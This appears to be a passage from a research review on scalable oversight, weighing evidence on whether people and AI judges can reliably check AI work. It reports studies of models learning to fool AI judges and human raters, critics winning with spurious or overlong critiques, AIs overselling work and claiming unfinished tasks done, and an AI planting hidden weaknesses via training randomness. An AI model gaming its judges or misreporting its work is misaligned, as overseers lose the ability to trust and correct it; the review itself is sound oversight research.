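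Jain and colleagues found that showing people only search results and quotes from sources raised their average accuracy without making them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. They tested several displays on the 280 sentences about which their AI was least confident. With this evidence alone, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to about 85% where the AI was right, but made people significantly worse where it was wrong.

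In many of these experiments, the assistance supported the answer people needed to question. The critiques that Saunders and colleagues tested, and those from the later CriticGPT, pointed out faults instead. That may explain why critiques helped people find more errors while suggested answers led them to catch fewer.

### Model judges are not a reliable substitute for people

Many recent experiments on debate use weaker AI models as judges in place of people. In a second study, Rahman and colleagues gave model judges the same claims about COVID-19. After a debate, the models were right 69.8% of the time, close to the 70.1% for people. When the researchers told the models to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, their accuracy rose to 78.5%. This change in instructions affected the models' accuracy more than debate had affected people's.

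Kenton and colleagues (2024) also used model judges and, according to *Confirmation bias*, found no consistent average advantage for debate over open consultancy. Their judges did better with debate when the AI under supervision was wrong, and worse when it was right.

Elasky and colleagues tested model judges that could see all the work. One model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, including one in which Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. In those three, judges with the critic accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as without it.

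The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings where the critic made no difference, judges checked much less once it joined, and they treated its opinion as evidence in itself. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement over the first critique. If people respond the same way, one good critique may be enough, but only if the supervisor still checks whether it is true.

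## What would a gap mean for scalable oversight?

The plan to supervise AI with assisted human judges depends on an argument with three steps:

1. Judging a piece of work is easier than producing it.
2. AI help keeps judging easier as models improve.
3. People with AI help can therefore give reliable feedback for training AI models.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that judges stay reliable when developers train a model to win their approval. Training rewards any answer the judges accept, including flawed ones they accept by mistake.

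Studies of people checking AI work unaided test whether judging is easy. Experiments in code review, medicine or law that compare aided and unaided checkers test whether AI help makes people better judges. Nearly all of these experiments used one model at one time, so they can't show whether the help keeps up as models improve. Only experiments that train a model against its judges test whether the judges stay reliable during that training.

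### Optimists expect people to recognise a flaw once an AI points it out

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating is easier than producing in most areas of life. For example, football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build.

Leike's evidence from research is weaker than it looks. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. But two committees that each accepted a random quarter of papers would still agree about 62% of the time, and committees can agree and both be wrong.

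AI help is meant to make evaluation easier still. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Leike gives the example of a codebase written by an AI. A person would struggle to find every bug in it, but if a second AI points to a line and an input that makes it fail, the person can easily confirm the problem. People could first train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, then use it to judge harder tasks, and use those judgements to train a better assistant. Leike admits that people would soon depend on assistants whose work they can't check directly, and that it is hard to know when to trust them. But the method only has to work until AI can do much of the research on making AI safe.

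Some evidence suggests that checking can also take an AI little computation. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's code reviewer caught a large share of known serious problems using a small fraction of the computation spent on writing the code. However, their test included only problems that people had already identified.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when people agree on what a good solution is and developers can rank solutions by quality and check large numbers of them quickly and accurately. Developers can make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance. But Wei gives examples where checking is harder than producing. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and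 someone can invent a diet in seconds that would take years to test. If Wei is right, AI will improve fastest at tasks that are easy to check, and people will need scalable oversight mainly for tasks that are harder to check.

### Sceptics expect people to get only the qualities they can check

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth guesses that Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, thinks solutions are generally easy to verify. If they are, people could delegate almost any work to AI and reject whatever was bad. Wentworth doubts that checking is so easy.

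In computer science, checking work can be harder than producing it. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. A reviewer doesn't have to deal with every possible program and can send back any code that isn't obviously right. But this fails when a flaw is hidden so well that the code looks obviously right.

Sceptics also argue that people who delegate work get the qualities they can check but may not get the others. Leike also gives the example of nutritional supplements. Shoppers can't measure what is in them, so the market is full of poor ones. A layperson can quickly check that a website's pages load but not that it stores passwords safely, so Wei's claim that any layperson can quickly verify that a website works is only partly true.

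Optimists and sceptics can both accept that people easily confirm many flaws once somebody points them out. They disagree about how many serious flaws an AI assistant would fail to report, or would report in a way that people couldn't confirm. It is difficult to settle this disagreement by collecting examples, because the collection would leave out any flaws that nobody noticed.

Leike qualifies his optimism in similar ways. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. For example, an AI could plant a hidden weakness in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If code might be dangerous to run, rewriting it may also be easier than looking for a hidden flaw.

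### Help with ordinary errors can fail after training

Suppose that a share $s$ of an AI's answers are sound, and that a judge accepts a share $a$ of the sound answers and a share $b$ of the flawed ones. The share of accepted answers that are flawed is

$$\frac{(1-s)\,b}{s\,a+(1-s)\,b}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of answers are sound. An unaided judge accepts 95% of the sound answers and 20% of the flawed ones. AI help halves the second figure to 10%, but training then makes flawed answers more convincing, so that 40% of them pass. For every 1,000 answers:

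| | Sound answers accepted | Flawed answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are flawed | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | 380 | 120 | 24% | 86% |
| Aided judge | 380 | 60 | 14% | 92% |
| Aided judge, after training | 380 | 240 | 39% | 74% |

An experimenter who tested the aided judge on the original answers would measure 92% accuracy and have no warning of the fall to 74%.

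Training can increase the share of flawed answers that an aided judge accepts, even if the judge gets no worse at spotting any particular kind of flaw. Suppose that one in 15 flawed answers has a subtle flaw, which the judge accepts 80% of the time, and the rest have obvious flaws, which the judge accepts 5% of the time. Then 10% of flawed answers pass. If training rewards accepted answers, subtle flaws become more common. Once seven in 15 flawed answers have subtle flaws, 40% pass.

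The help may still have been useful, because an unaided judge would probably have done even worse after training. Training may also increase the share of sound answers. If that share rose from 40% to 70%, only about 15% of accepted answers would be flawed, even if the judge accepted 40% of flawed answers. The outcome depends on whether the model's work improves faster than its ability to get flawed work accepted.

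### Models have learned to fool AI judges, but critics can help

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school maths problems, rewarding solutions that an AI judge considered correct without seeing the right answers. Over training, judges accepted more and more solutions, but the models' accuracy on new problems never measurably improved, and it often fell. When the smaller model was trained, the share of wrong solutions that one judge accepted rose from 27% to 86%. For the best judge, it rose from 16% to 47%, so the rise from 10% to 40% in the invented example is plausible.

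When Wang rewarded the larger model for right answers instead, its accuracy rose by about five percentage points, so it could learn more than the judges had taught it. The smaller model showed no clear gain even then. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were generally harder to fool.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether help could keep a weak judge from being fooled, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. At Google DeepMind, they trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge worked alone, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. In another version, they also trained the model to act as a critic that tried to convince the judge a solution was wrong. With the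 critic's help, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%. Training on the right answers gave 77.3%.

The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points because, without an answer key, a developer wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

In early tests, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing long critiques, which won almost every time whether or not the solution was wrong. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but left the critic less room to explain real flaws. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by another team in which the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms. AI help can keep a judge reliable during training, but developers also have to stop the assistant from misleading the judge.

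These experiments used AI judges that never changed. A person might notice a new trick and start looking for it, but might also get tired or trust a fluent argument too much.

The evidence from human judges is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to score well on substitutes for human approval, then asked people to judge their answers without AI help. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. After training, the share of wrong answers about texts that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one training method and from 47% to 70% with the other. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

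However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims, though they acknowledge in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* that their evidence is not comprehensive. It therefore remains unclear how much ordinary training teaches models to mislead people.

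Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AIs in everyday use that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger or harder tasks. This is one writer's experience, but it suggests that flaws may be hardest to spot in the work where people most need help.

### Workplace studies could be too gloomy or too hopeful about oversight

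Workplace reviewers are often in a hurry, so their results may understate what careful judges could do. Leike reports that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 50,000 human comparisons. OpenAI's contractors typically spent 50 minutes on a code critique. If each comparison had taken that long, the total would have been about 42,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 21 people. A large company could afford that for an important model, though it would cost more if training required more judgements. Developers can also give judges information that ordinary reviewers lack, such as tests written for the task.

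Imperfect feedback can also be useful for training. If a judge's mistakes are random, they mostly average out, and the model still earns more approval for sound answers than for flawed ones. Predictable mistakes are more dangerous because a model can learn to exploit them. An AI assistant that raises recall may therefore do little for training if people still miss the same kinds of flaw every time. Most workplace studies report how many errors people miss, but not how predictable those misses are.

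In other ways, workplace results may make scalable oversight look easier than it is. A colleague who makes a mistake usually isn't trying to hide it, and a cancer doesn't adapt to the radiologist. But when a model is trained against its judges, its remaining errors are increasingly the ones those judges miss. People also use workplace tools on tasks that experts understand, while scalable oversight is meant for tasks that experts may not understand.

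Better assistants could help, but the AI they check often improves too. A study in which people review human work with a new model shows how useful the model is as an assistant, but not whether it would help people check work by an equally capable AI.

Workplace studies are therefore better evidence about how people use AI assistance than about whether oversight will work. If programmers stop searching where the AI has found nothing, people who supervise AI may do the same, and training could then make that habit more harmful.

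### Auditors need to catch flaws that the checkers miss

Developers could use AI to check every answer and have people audit a sample. Leike, now at Anthropic, describes a similar approach in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), in which one AI tries to get the model to misbehave and another judges the result. Leike calls this a very imperfect measure of alignment, but the best available. By this measure, models became much better behaved during 2025. But people can still read and understand what today's models produce, and Leike says Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on supervising hard tasks with no clear right answer.

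An audit can give false reassurance if the auditors miss the same flaws as the checker. In the invented example, suppose an auditor re-examines the accepted answers and finds every obvious flaw but no subtle ones. The auditor would find flaws in about 6% of accepted answers before training and in fewer than 3% afterward, because subtle flaws have replaced many of the obvious ones. Quality would appear to have improved, although the true share of flawed answers had risen from 14% to 39%. Auditors therefore need more than the everyday checkers have, such as more time, outside experts or experiments that test an answer's predictions.

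AI checkers are also still unreliable on the kind of work Leike most wants to automate. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from published AI papers and planted a flaw in a copy of each. They showed models each pair in both orders, asked which version was sounder, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the original both times. Claude Opus 5 got 78% right, compared with 43% for the older Opus 4.6 and 25% for random guessing.

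The models sometimes preferred a flawed design because it was more specific or followed common practice, qualities a persuasive proposal would also have. The test may understate the best models' ability, because Ebadian and colleagues removed easy items and estimate that about 14% of the remaining items were invalid.

### Sending people the hardest cases works only if they are better at them

Another option is to let AI decide most cases and leave the hardest to people. But cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too, which is partly why Xu and colleagues gained almost nothing from choosing cases by confidence.

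It may be better to divide cases between people and AI by type. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, people were good at noticing warning signs that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI was better at catching sabotage hidden in routine operations. A developer could have people review cases that look like fraud even when the AI is confident. The participants were members of the public, so experts might contribute more, particularly on technical questions.

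### A proof can be correct and still prove the wrong thing

For some tasks, a computer can check a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so nobody has to judge how convincing the proof is. But people still have to judge whether the specification describes what they wanted.

For example, suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, but the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. That omission is easy to spot, but it is much harder to specify everything that matters about an email program, let alone what would make an AI's advice honest. In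 the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds considers such proofs an important part of a range of safety methods but warns against claiming too much for them.

Proofs can still make people's work much easier, since a reviewer might read a one-page specification instead of 10,000 lines of code. But the reviewer then needs help finding what the specification leaves out, and AI checkers are often weak at noticing omissions.

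### What people add when AI checks better alone

If an AI checks work better than people do, letting people overrule it can make the results worse. Suppose the AI judges 950 of 1,000 answers correctly, and a person would correct 10 of its 50 mistakes. Letting the person overrule the AI improves the total only if they wrongly overrule fewer than 10 of its 950 correct judgments, or about 1%. If the AI improves to 990 correct judgments and the person still corrects a fifth of its mistakes, that limit falls to about 0.2%. More wrong corrections are acceptable if the mistakes people catch are much more harmful than the ones they introduce. Otherwise, people have to overrule the AI more selectively as it improves.

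People may still be useful because they make different mistakes from AI models. A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* argues that science corrects itself partly because independent groups make different errors and criticise each other. If closely related models do the research and check it, they may all miss the same error. A person who is less accurate than any of the models could still catch it. To preserve this independence, a developer could have some people judge a sample of the work without seeing the AI's opinion, then investigate disagreements rather than automatically accept either answer.

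People also know things about what they want that an AI may not. Jain and colleagues argue that people will need to keep confirming that AI acts in line with human values, because those values change and an AI can't work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. One reader objected that an AI might predict people's choices well, and that people can misjudge what they would want if they knew more. But even a good prediction doesn't give an AI people's permission to act on it.

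Leike hopes that AI will eventually do all the intellectual work of evaluation, so that people can concentrate on expressing their preferences, but notes that this is hard when people don't understand what is going on. For example, someone choosing between two economic policies can say whether they care more about jobs or prices, but may have to rely on an AI to predict how each policy would affect both. If the predictions are wrong and nobody can tell, the person may choose the policy they would otherwise have rejected.
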